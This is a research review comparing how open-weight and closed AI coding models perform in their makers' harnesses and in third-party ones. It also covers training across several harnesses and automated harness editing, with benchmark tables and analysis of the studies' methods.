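If closed models also do better in their makers' harnesses, we can learn little about open-weight models from such an advantage. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi tested two closed models in their makers' harnesses and in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. Each model attempted 80 private tasks twice in each harness. The table gives the share solved in each harness and the lead in the maker's harness, in percentage points with its 95% interval.

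| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | 1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) |

Neither model shows a clear advantage in either direction, though the intervals are wide enough to include an advantage of several points. Arjmandi chose the tasks from a set of 256 after a trial run of both models in their native harnesses, and deliberately kept all 24 on which the two had different results, so the tasks are not a random sample.

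The average for Claude Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. The native harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from real code repositories but led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. To test whether this contrast could be chance, Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, and a contrast as large appeared in only about 3 of 1,000 shuffles. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 did not show the same pattern. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses and did about equally well in both on repository tasks.

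The comparison also depends on how slow runs are scored. Arjmandi stopped every attempt after 20 minutes and tested whatever code existed by then. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents hit this limit in 32 of 160 attempts and the native harness in one. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct fix, so they counted as successes. If every attempt that hit the limit had counted as a failure, as an early plan for the study specified, the native harnesses would have led by about 6 points with Opus and 3 with GPT-5.5. The native harnesses finished on time more often but weren't clearly better at finding a solution.

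Liu and Han's results with Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest a small advantage at most. Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger set, but these leads were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It had no lead on the hard tasks.

Outside coding, *ClawsBench* (2026) found a much larger advantage for native harnesses. The benchmark tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces. It compared four closed models in their makers' harnesses and in OpenClaw, a third-party harness, with and without extra written guidance. The table shows the native harnesses' lead in task success, in points.

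| Model | Native harness | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 |

The guidance combined a general prompt with instructions for the particular kind of work. It removed most of the advantage without changing the models' weights, so these models could evidently work in OpenClaw once they had the right information. Habits fixed by training would have been harder to overcome this way. The result also shows that closed models can perform much worse in a third-party harness, so large losses are not limited to open-weight models.

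### Open and closed models in the same study

Two studies compare how much open and closed models gain from their native harnesses under the same conditions. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.019 higher in Codex than in Claude Code, while Kimi scored 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. Compared with OpenCode, the advantage was only 0.005 for GPT-5.5 and 0.009 for Kimi. Whether the open-weight model relies more on its native harness therefore depends on which third-party harness it is compared with.

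Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, ran five models in their native harnesses and in two third-party ones. Each model had to improve the code of another agent's harness. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A gain of 0.5 means the model closed half the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. The researchers used four jobs and ran each combination three times. The table shows the average gain over the four jobs, calculated from their results.

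| Model | Native harness | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

No model averaged higher in its native harness than in every other harness. Kimi K3 is the only model that did better in its native harness than in OpenCode on all four jobs. But it did at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in its native harness on all four, so its OpenCode results may not mean that open-weight models lose more in third-party harnesses. Many of the individual differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

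Each study includes only one open-weight model in its comparison, a Kimi model in both cases. The studies provide no good evidence that the native advantage is generally larger for open-weight models than for closed ones, but they are too small to show that it is the same.

### Large gaps between third-party harnesses

Many comparisons can't measure a native advantage because neither harness belongs to the model's maker. They can still show how far a model's score moves for other reasons. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from other makers in Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks, such as cleaning and interpreting laboratory data. A language model graded the results out of 100 using experts' criteria, without being told which model had produced them.

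| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | 14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

Suppose GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47 in its maker's harness. A researcher would report a native advantage of 14 points if they compared that score only with Codex, and none if they compared it only with Claude Code. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is even larger for the closed Gemini model, and in the opposite direction. A study with one native and one third-party harness can't separate a native advantage from the ordinary fit between a model and a harness.

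The two open-weight models in the table, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3, did better in Claude Code in all three scientific fields the benchmark reports. Familiarity might explain this for GLM, since Zhipu uses Claude Code for some of its evaluations. But GLM-5.3-Flash did not show as large a gap between Claude Code and Codex in imec's coding tests, so its advantage in Claude Code may be limited to scientific work.

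*PatentAgentBench* (2026) compared four agent harnesses on patent work, including the native harnesses of two closed models. Neither model did best in its native harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had its highest average in Claude Code instead of Codex, and Claude Opus had its highest in Hermes, a third-party harness. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax-M3 all did best in Claude Code, while GLM-5.3 did best in Codex. Across the six models that ran in all four harnesses, Claude Code had the highest average, at 30.3, compared with 24.1 to 25.4 for the others.

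### Three groups of open-weight models

Open-weight models include research fine-tunes, small models that people run locally, and large models from major developers. The amount of evidence that performance drops in third-party harnesses varies greatly among these groups.

The evidence that models do best in their native harness is strongest for research fine-tunes. DeepSWE-preview lost 3 points outside its training harness, and Thangarajah and colleagues' models lost up to 29, excluding the format failure in OpenCode. Such models will probably do somewhat worse in other harnesses, but how much worse is hard to predict. Their native harness is often software that someone else built, such as OpenHands.

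Studies of small models that people run locally have documented large drops in particular harnesses, but they mostly haven't shown that these models do better in their makers' own. For example, Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, but they compared three third-party harnesses and did not test Qwen Code, its maker's harness. Mavrin's work on gpt-oss-20b is the best evidence of a native advantage among these models, though it lacks a baseline score in an ordinary third-party harness.

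Local users may also lose more performance than these studies suggest. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B at 16-bit precision with a context window of 131,000 tokens. At that precision, the weights alone need about 54 gigabytes of memory, more than most home graphics cards have. For a local user, a quantized copy, a shorter context window and a badly chosen parser can each cause additional tool calls to fail, regardless of who made the harness.

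The evidence doesn't show that recent large models from major developers consistently do better in their makers' own harnesses. DeepSeek's and Kimi's models did about as well in at least one third-party harness as in their makers' own, and Zhipu claims an advantage of only 2.4 points for its harness, ZCode. Moving between third-party harnesses can still lower these models' scores by several points. Hu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by less than one point on issue repair, but by about 7 points when the task was to rebuild a whole program.

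Two large models are exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored at least 15 points lower in every third-party harness tested than in OpenAI's own at medium effort. Devstral-2 scored nearly 29 points lower in one harness than in another, and its maker built neither. So a large open-weight model from a major developer can still do very badly in a particular harness, but the recent DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models usually do not.

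## Whether training on several harnesses removes the gap

If training in one harness causes the mismatch, training in several should reduce it. A model might learn the conventions of each harness in the mix and do well in those. Or it might learn to pick up any harness's conventions from the harness's instructions, and so do well in one it has never seen. Only the second ability would help with third-party harnesses in general, because nobody can train a model in every harness that users will later write. Most published tests measure how well models do in the harnesses they were trained in.

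### What model makers vary

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes three kinds of variation, one for each form of overfitting that the KwaiKAT team identified. The first is the format of tool calls, which the model may write as structured function calls, blocks of code or tagged text. The second is the history, which a harness may keep in full, cut to the most recent part or replace with a summary. The third is control flow, which ranges from a bare loop of calls and results to explicit planning and reflection.

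The team makes some of these changes without running another harness. It randomly rewrites tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts without changing what each tool does. In an invented example, a tool might be called `read_file` and take the argument `path` in one version of a task, but be called `open_doc` and take `target` in another. The tests check only the finished code, so they work for every version. The team also adds faults such as missing dependencies, failed commands and truncated output to teach the model to continue after an error.

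Another method is to record trajectories in many harnesses. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training this open-weight model on trajectories that a larger Qwen model produced in six harnesses: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. The team also trained the model to write tool calls in several notations, including JSON, XML and Python styles. JSON is awkward for code because every quotation mark and line break needs an escape character. The team's XML-style format avoids this.

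Both methods supply examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes it as the final stage. Doing it in several real harnesses is harder than training on examples, because the harness determines what goes into each prompt and may start sub-agents or compact the history partway through. Training software is normally designed to control all of that itself.

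*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a proxy between the harness and the model. The harness runs unmodified, and the proxy records each prompt and reply. When the attempt ends, the software combines these records with the reward and trains the model on them. This requires no access to the harness's internals, so it works even with closed-source harnesses.

KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses a similar go-between. Its reinforcement learning includes mini-SWE-agent, whose simple trajectories give a clean training signal, and harnesses that the team treats as opaque, such as Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. The opaque harnesses often compact the history, which splits one session into several training samples that begin differently but share one outcome. Whole attempts are hard to compare after this split, so the team uses an algorithm that estimates the value of each step.

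The KwaiKAT team tested the finished model mainly in Claude Code, one of the harnesses it had trained in, and reports no comparison with a version trained in a single harness. The model's good scores therefore don't show how much it gained from training in several harnesses.

### One harness or three

Yu and colleagues made that comparison by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking twice on the same tasks, with the same recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The tasks were everyday office jobs, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, so this is indirect evidence about coding. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the ClawEval benchmark.

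| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which was used in that training. Training in all three harnesses raised it by 9.5 and 20.3 points, so training in ZeroClaw alone produced about a third of that gain in OpenClaw and less than a quarter in Codex. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, and the two smaller gains could partly be chance, but the 15.7-point difference between the trained models in Codex is hard to explain by chance.

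The bottom row shows that training in a harness helps a model in that harness. It does not show that varied training prepares a model for a new harness, because the model had already trained in OpenClaw and Codex. Training on several harnesses also did not lower the ZeroClaw score, which rose by a further 2.5 points.

The last row also matches the scores of the project's main model exactly, and that model trained in a fourth setting, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The "three-harness" model may therefore be the main model, though this would not change the main lesson about Codex.

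Even after training in all three harnesses, the model did far better in ZeroClaw than in the others. ZeroClaw's lead over Codex shrank from 20.3 points before training to 16.0 afterwards, but its lead over OpenClaw grew from 21.1 to 27.6. Some of the gap probably comes from the design of the harnesses, which training can make a model familiar with but can't improve. ZeroClaw lets researchers add the benchmark's tools directly, whereas OpenClaw and Codex receive them through written instruction files, and OpenClaw's prompts are far longer.

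A gap can also grow because the model has learned to use the better harness. In *Orchard*, Peng and colleagues trained an office agent in both ZeroClaw and a simple loop, and counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. ZeroClaw's lead grew from 4.9 points before training to 14.3 after. Both scores rose, so the wider gap was not a sign of failure. Whether training raises the score in the harness where someone wants to use the model is more useful to know than the size of the gap.

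### A harness absent from training

Of these models, only Orchard's coding model has a clear test in a harness absent from its training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on about 107,000 trajectories, 89% from mini-SWE-agent and 11% from OpenHands. They then compared it with two other open models in Kimi-CLI, Moonshot AI's command-line harness. None of the three models' training data was collected in Kimi-CLI. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, and a dagger marks a score published by the model's developers.

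| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 45.0 |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4† | 54.9 | 3.6 |
| Scale-SWE | 64.0† | malformed calls | malformed calls |

Orchard-SWE scored 19.3 points lower in Kimi-CLI than in mini-SWE-agent, but it could still complete tasks. Scale-SWE produced only malformed calls in both harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Kimi-CLI, Orchard-SWE solved 20.1% of the tasks and OpenSWE-32B solved none.

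Peng and colleagues attribute these differences to the variety in their data, which covers two harnesses, two teacher models and two sources of tasks. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways. OpenSWE-32B started from a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, without the later training that usually teaches a model to follow instructions and call tools. Orchard-SWE started from a model that already had such training, which may have helped it with an unfamiliar format. Scale-SWE is a fairer comparison because its starting model is from the same family as Orchard-SWE's and is the same size. Its collapse is good evidence that a model can score well in one harness and be completely unable to work in another.

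It is also unclear how much of Orchard-SWE's own loss comes from unfamiliarity, because Kimi-CLI may suit a model of this size less well. A score for the untrained model in Kimi-CLI would help settle this. The untrained model solved 22.0% in OpenHands. If it does no better in Kimi-CLI, training at least doubled the model's score in a harness not used in training, and most of the gain carried over.

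The OpenHands column gives clearer evidence that a small amount of variety can help. In a separate experiment with about 12,000 trajectories, a model trained only in mini-SWE-agent scored 57.9% there and 19.0% in OpenHands, slightly below the untrained model's 22.0%. A model trained only in OpenHands scored 53.5% there and 28.0% in mini-SWE-agent. The full data set contains about as many OpenHands trajectories as the second model was trained on, apparently the same ones, and the rest all come from mini-SWE-agent. Training on the full set still raised the OpenHands score from 53.5% to 62.1%.

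Trajectories from mini-SWE-agent did not help in OpenHands by themselves, but they seem to have become useful there once the model had also been trained on OpenHands's conventions. This suggests that the model learns general debugging skills in one harness but needs some examples from another before it can use them there. The comparison was not controlled, because the larger data set also included output from a second teacher model and parts of failed attempts.

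A direct test of variety would train versions of one model on trajectories from two, three and four harnesses, keeping the total number of trajectories the same, and test each version in a harness left out of training. None of these projects reports such a test, so it is unclear how many harnesses are enough, or whether a fourth adds any benefit that randomly renaming tools would not.

### Varied data with uneven results

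Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which was trained on trajectories in many formats, is the main counterexample to the idea that training on several harnesses removes the gap. In their own runs, Thangarajah and colleagues found that it solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, close to its published score in OpenHands, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. They conclude that mixing harnesses is not enough.

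The result only partly supports that conclusion. The model beat its untrained base in all four harnesses, by more than 20 points in OpenHands and Claude Code and by about 8 in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The base model was also weakest in those last two, so that weakness existed before the varied training, which did not remove it.

Thangarajah and colleagues describe the data only as "diverse multi-format trajectories", so it is unclear which of the four harnesses were new to the model. If many trajectories resembled those from OpenHands and Claude Code and few resembled those from the other two, Nex-N1 would fit the pattern in the OpenForge and Orchard results. But SWE-Lego, which trained only on OpenHands trajectories, gained 29.6 points in mini-SWE-agent, almost four times as much as Nex-N1. Training on many formats therefore does not guarantee better transfer than training on good data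 from one harness.

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about the same in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, solving 70.6% of tasks in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. All three harnesses were in its training mix, so this is again a test of familiar harnesses. Its scores were less even on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst results in these three harnesses, calculated from the scores in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*.

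| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next has the smallest difference between harnesses of the six models on SWE-bench Verified and the largest on the other benchmark. Chance probably accounts for a few points in either direction. Even so, nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence that a model no longer depends on its harness.

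The Qwen Team has better evidence about tool-call formats, which are only one part of a harness. Its model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of tool-call templates in training increased, with the amount of data and the training settings unchanged. The team doesn't say whether the format used in the test was among those templates.

The team also tested whether models write calls in the exact format each of five coding tools requires, without asking them to solve the task. Qwen3-Coder-Next was correct 92.7% of the time on average and at least 83% of the time with every tool. GLM-4.7 was correct 100% of the time with one tool and never with another. GPT-5.2, a closed model, ranged from 14% to 84%.

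These figures show that a strong model may handle only a few formats well, but they favor Qwen3-Coder-Next because its team built the benchmark and used internal benchmarks to guide the choice of training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly higher, at 93.7%, without that advantage.

### Imitation or practice

Both imitation and reinforcement learning can teach a model a harness's conventions, and the number of imitation examples probably affects how much is left for reinforcement learning to teach. Orchard-SWE scored 62.1% in OpenHands after imitation alone, with about 12,000 trajectories from that harness. Yu and colleagues had only 892 trajectories across all their harnesses. In Codex, imitation raised their model's score from 12.2% to 21.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.5%, so reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the gain. In the simpler ZeroClaw, where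 imitation had already brought the model to 44.5%, reinforcement learning added only 4 points.

Some of what the model learned in training was not specific to one harness. Yu and colleagues compared 100 trajectories from before and after reinforcement learning in Codex, and found that the trained model checked its work and recovered from failed commands more often. Those habits should help in any harness, although recovering from errors remained the model's weakest skill.

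Reinforcement learning may also make a model generalize less well. Peng and colleagues applied it to two versions of their model, using only mini-SWE-agent. The version first trained to imitate only 512 trajectories improved on SWE-bench Multilingual from 22.0% to 28.7%. The version trained to imitate the full set improved on SWE-bench Verified from 64.3% to 67.5% but got slightly worse on the multilingual tasks. These results concern new tasks, not new harnesses, but they are still a reason for caution about Orchard's 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. The other scores in that comparison match the model before reinforcement learning, and further training in mini-SWE-agent could have raised or lowered the Kimi-CLI score.

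### Similar harnesses and larger models

A harness that resembles the training harness should be easier for a model to use, but it may not be obvious which similarities matter. OpenClaw is more closely related to ZeroClaw than Codex is, yet training in ZeroClaw alone helped slightly less in OpenClaw than in Codex. Prompt length and how tools are provided to the model may matter more than how closely the harnesses are related. Peng and colleagues don't analyse which features of Kimi-CLI caused trouble, so their result can't show which similarities matter.

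These experiments also don't show whether larger models need less variety in their training harnesses, because the controlled comparisons all used models with about 30 billion parameters. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, can work in many harnesses without a collapse in performance, but their developers have not published versions trained in a single harness for comparison. Their consistency could come from size, varied training or both.

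## Whether a harness can be fitted to a model without retraining

Most people who run an open-weight model cannot retrain it, but they can edit an open-source harness. Some researchers have edited harnesses by hand. Mavrin gave gpt-oss the tools it was trained to use, and Hu and colleagues added tools and sub-agents to mini-SWE-agent to make NanoHarness. Others have automated the editing, so they can build a separate harness for each model and test whether one model's harness helps another.

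A higher score after such an edit can have three causes. The edit may restore ability that the old harness blocked, meaning the model could already solve the tasks in another set-up. It may add ability from outside, for example through code that does a step the model gets wrong, or through extra attempts at each task. Or it may overfit the harness to a benchmark by including answers or patterns found only there. Added ability is as useful to a user as restored ability, but only restored ability shows that the old harness was holding the model back.

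### A model that edits its own harness

The automatic methods share one procedure. A model attempts a set of tasks in a simple starting harness. A language model called the optimizer reads the trajectories of the failed attempts and proposes changes to the prompts, tools or control rules. The method tests each change, usually on tasks whose trajectories the optimizer hasn't read, and keeps the ones that help. The weights stay the same throughout.

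In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same model to attempt the tasks and to edit the harness. Their system first groups failures that share both a final cause and the behaviour that led to it. For example, if one attempt runs out of time because the agent kept repeating a command and another because it started a slow download, they go in separate groups because they need different edits. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group.

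The model reads trajectories only from the "held-in" tasks. The system tests each edit on those and on a separate "held-out" set, and keeps the edit if:

Δin ≥ 0, Δout ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

Here Δin and Δout are the changes in the number of successes on the held-in and held-out sets. An edit that gains five held-in successes but loses one held-out success is therefore rejected.

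The table shows pass rates on the held-out tasks, in percent, before and after the edits. AppWorld tests work across several simulated applications.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

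All nine scores rose, though some sets are small. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one extra success in 66 attempts.

Many of the edits address failures described earlier. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. With the edited harness, which responds to a tool error with an instruction to find and create any missing file, the model finished the task. The harness for MiniMax M2.5 includes an instruction to write a first version of the output early, and it interrupts the model after 50 tool messages. The harness for GLM-5 includes an instruction to make newly installed tools available in later shell sessions.

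The edits differ between models, but most of the advice in them could help any model, so the differences don't show that the gains are specific to each model. Testing that would require running each model in a harness edited for another.

The held-out scores are also probably too high, because the same tasks are used to choose which edits to keep. If an edit has no effect and ties are rare, each set's score is about as likely to rise as to fall, so the edit passes about one time in four, when both scores happen to rise by chance. Zhang and colleagues attempted each task twice, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

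### Results on sealed tasks

A sealed test set avoids this bias because nobody uses it to propose or choose edits. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Self-Harness and three similar methods and tested them on a sealed set of 108 recent GitHub issues. Qwen3.8-27B solved 34.0% of the issues in the starting harness and 29.6% in the one that the rebuilt Self-Harness produced.

This is weaker evidence against Self-Harness than it seems. Wang and colleagues kept its way of analysing failures, but they used a second model as the optimizer, chose the final harness by a different rule, and ran the procedure only once with this model. With a pair of closed models, three runs averaged 29.3%, compared with 28.7% for the starting harness. Neither test reproduced the large gains in the original study.

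VERSE, a method for editing harnesses, lets the optimizer try an edit on a few training tasks before submitting it. In its developers' tests, the best harness it produced raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 34.0% to 42.3% on the sealed tasks. On 107 newer tasks, most of them in programming languages absent from the training set, the score rose from 27.4% to 37.7%. So editing a harness can produce gains that carry over to new tasks, although these results come from the best of several configurations.

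Even so, useful edits were rare. Across 18 runs of the various methods, the optimizers predicted which failing tasks each edit would fix, but only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next round. Half of all changes in outcome disappeared when the researchers reran the task. Counting only the changes that the rerun confirmed, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134.

### Borrowing another model's harness

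*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a harness suits only the model it was built for. The agents in the study repair security vulnerabilities. Each agent gets a program and an input that triggers a flaw, and its patch succeeds if the program still builds and the input no longer triggers the flaw. The starting harness is a single agent with a shell.

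In each round, the model attempts each of 24 training vulnerabilities twice. The optimizer, usually Claude Opus 5.5, reads the attempts and writes two alternative sets of up to six edits. The system compares both with the current harness on 40 other tasks, then repeats the comparison for the better one with fresh runs to guard against edits that did better by luck. When building harnesses for two Gemma models, the system rejected the proposed edits in 17 of 22 rounds.

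On 200 vulnerabilities from SEC-bench, a security benchmark, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 45.5% to 77.7%, the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B's from 4.8% to 40.8%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 59.5% to 91.8%. gpt-oss-120b kept corrupting files when it edited them through the shell, so the optimizer added an `apply_patch` tool, the same fix Mavrin had found by hand.

Gemma-4-31B's main problem was repetition. In one case, the model found the crashing function within a few steps, then printed the same 30 lines of code or the same definition 133 times in a row until it reached the step limit. The edited harness requires a written hypothesis before each command, interrupts the agent after three repeated commands and lets it restart with a note to itself. With these changes, the model fixed the same flaw in 17 steps. The harness added control that the model lacked, but the model worked out the repair itself,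 so it can be hard to tell whether a harness adds an ability or restores one the model already had.

Lbath and colleagues then ran some models in harnesses built for other models. The table shows how many points each model's score changed from its score in the starting harness, and which model edited the harness.

| Model being tested | Harness built for | Optimizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | Claude Opus 5.5 | +32.2 |
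| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +26.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +24.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | +6.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 5.5 | +32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 |

Most of Gemma-4-31B's gain from a new harness did not depend on the harness being built for that model. Lbath and colleagues conclude that each model gains most from its own harness, since Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points in its own and 24.5 in one built for another model. But Claude Opus 5.5 built the first harness, and the weaker Muse-Glimmer-30B built the second. When Muse-Glimmer-30B built both, the gains were 26.7 and 24.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

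The results for gpt-oss-120b are better evidence that some harness edits suit only certain models. With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the optimizer in both cases, gpt-oss-120b gained 3.8 points in its own harness and lost 12.2 in the borrowed one, a difference of 16 points. The borrowed harness may have directed it away from the editing tool it was trained to use, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

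Other transfers also had mixed results. Nemotron-3.5 lost 3.0 points in Gemma-4-31B's harness and gained nothing in Gemma-4-E4B's. Wang and colleagues found that a harness tuned to one model mostly stopped helping when they switched models. But in *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness that Claude Opus 4.6 had optimized for itself raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6% on GAIA2, a test of general-purpose assistants. The two models come from the same family, which may have made the transfer easier.

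The optimizer's strength mattered a great deal. Gemma-4-31B gained only 6.5 points when it edited its own harness, so a model that can use a better harness may not be able to design one. The stronger optimizers may have passed repair knowledge to the weaker models, especially as the optimizers could read the developers' fixes for the training vulnerabilities. This is less likely because the training projects were absent from the test benchmarks and a filter removed edits that named files or functions from the fixes. When the researchers withheld the fixes, Gemma-4-E4B still rose from 4.0% to 20.2% after a shorter build.

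Retraining Gemma-4-31B by reinforcement learning on the same vulnerabilities also reached 77.7%, but it took 1,408 training attempts, compared with 190 for the harness method. This comparison overstates the harness method's efficiency because it excludes the many runs used to test each edit. Still, the method has practical advantages: it needs no access to the weights, and the optimizer calls for the build cost about $22.

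### Fitting the harness to a small context window

A harness can also be fitted to the limits of the machine that runs the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two ways of handling conversation history in one harness. The first sends the full conversation with every call and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. The second starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the newest four results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, with tighter length limits as they age. In one session, it cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters.

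The second version also tells the model to change approach when it repeats a failing command, and it corrects a few predictable command mistakes. Lewis tested all the changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes. The last two columns count the tasks that only one version solved.

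| Window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history | Only full | Only shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

Shortening the history clearly restored ability the model already had, because the model solved 102 of the tasks with the plain history when the window was large enough. It solved 59 fewer with the small window, and shortening the history recovered 29 of those, or about half. The exact share is uncertain because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times and each version attempted each task only once.

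The gain was not limited to one model. Lewis used the same settings with three other models in the 20,480-token window. Solved tasks rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron, although chance could explain Nemotron's increase. The settings compensate for a shortage of context space, which affects all four models.

The full-history version is an unusually weak baseline, since Claude Code and OpenCode already compact long histories. Part of the gain also comes from the model working for longer. In the small context window, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took 6,517 turns with the shortened history and 3,280 with the full one, which often filled the window.

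On FeatureBench, a harder coding benchmark, the package helped even when the context window had plenty of room. With a 262,144-token window, the average share of target tests that the model's code fixed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, though the model completed five tasks with either version. Freeing space in the window can't explain most of this gain, so other parts of the package may have helped.

### Harnesses for very small models

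Models small enough for a laptop often fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a harness for models with one to nine billion parameters. When a model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks the working directory and rejects the signal if, for example, a required file is missing.

In a comparison of four open-source harnesses on 18 tasks and four models, Mingbird averaged 0.886, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were based on the files each run left behind. The smallest model, with about two billion parameters, accounted for much of the difference. In the other three harnesses, it scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes.

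In a separate test, turning off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task prompt didn't restore the score, so running the check worked better than asking the model to do it.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a second study by the same researchers, complicates this explanation. They ran models of 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters in Mingbird, Pi, OpenCode, Goose and mini-SWE-agent. Mingbird had the highest average score at every size, but turning off all six completion checks made no statistically significant difference at any size. Removing one rule that blocks repeated calls lowered the 0.75-billion-parameter model's score by 0.411 and left eight of its 18 tasks without any output file.

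A harness seems to help the smallest model mainly by keeping it working on the task. Across all five harnesses, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 exited normally. The share of runs that produced none ranged from 6% in Mingbird to 69% in mini-SWE-agent. A bare harness is therefore a poor choice for a model this small, even though it sends the shortest instructions.

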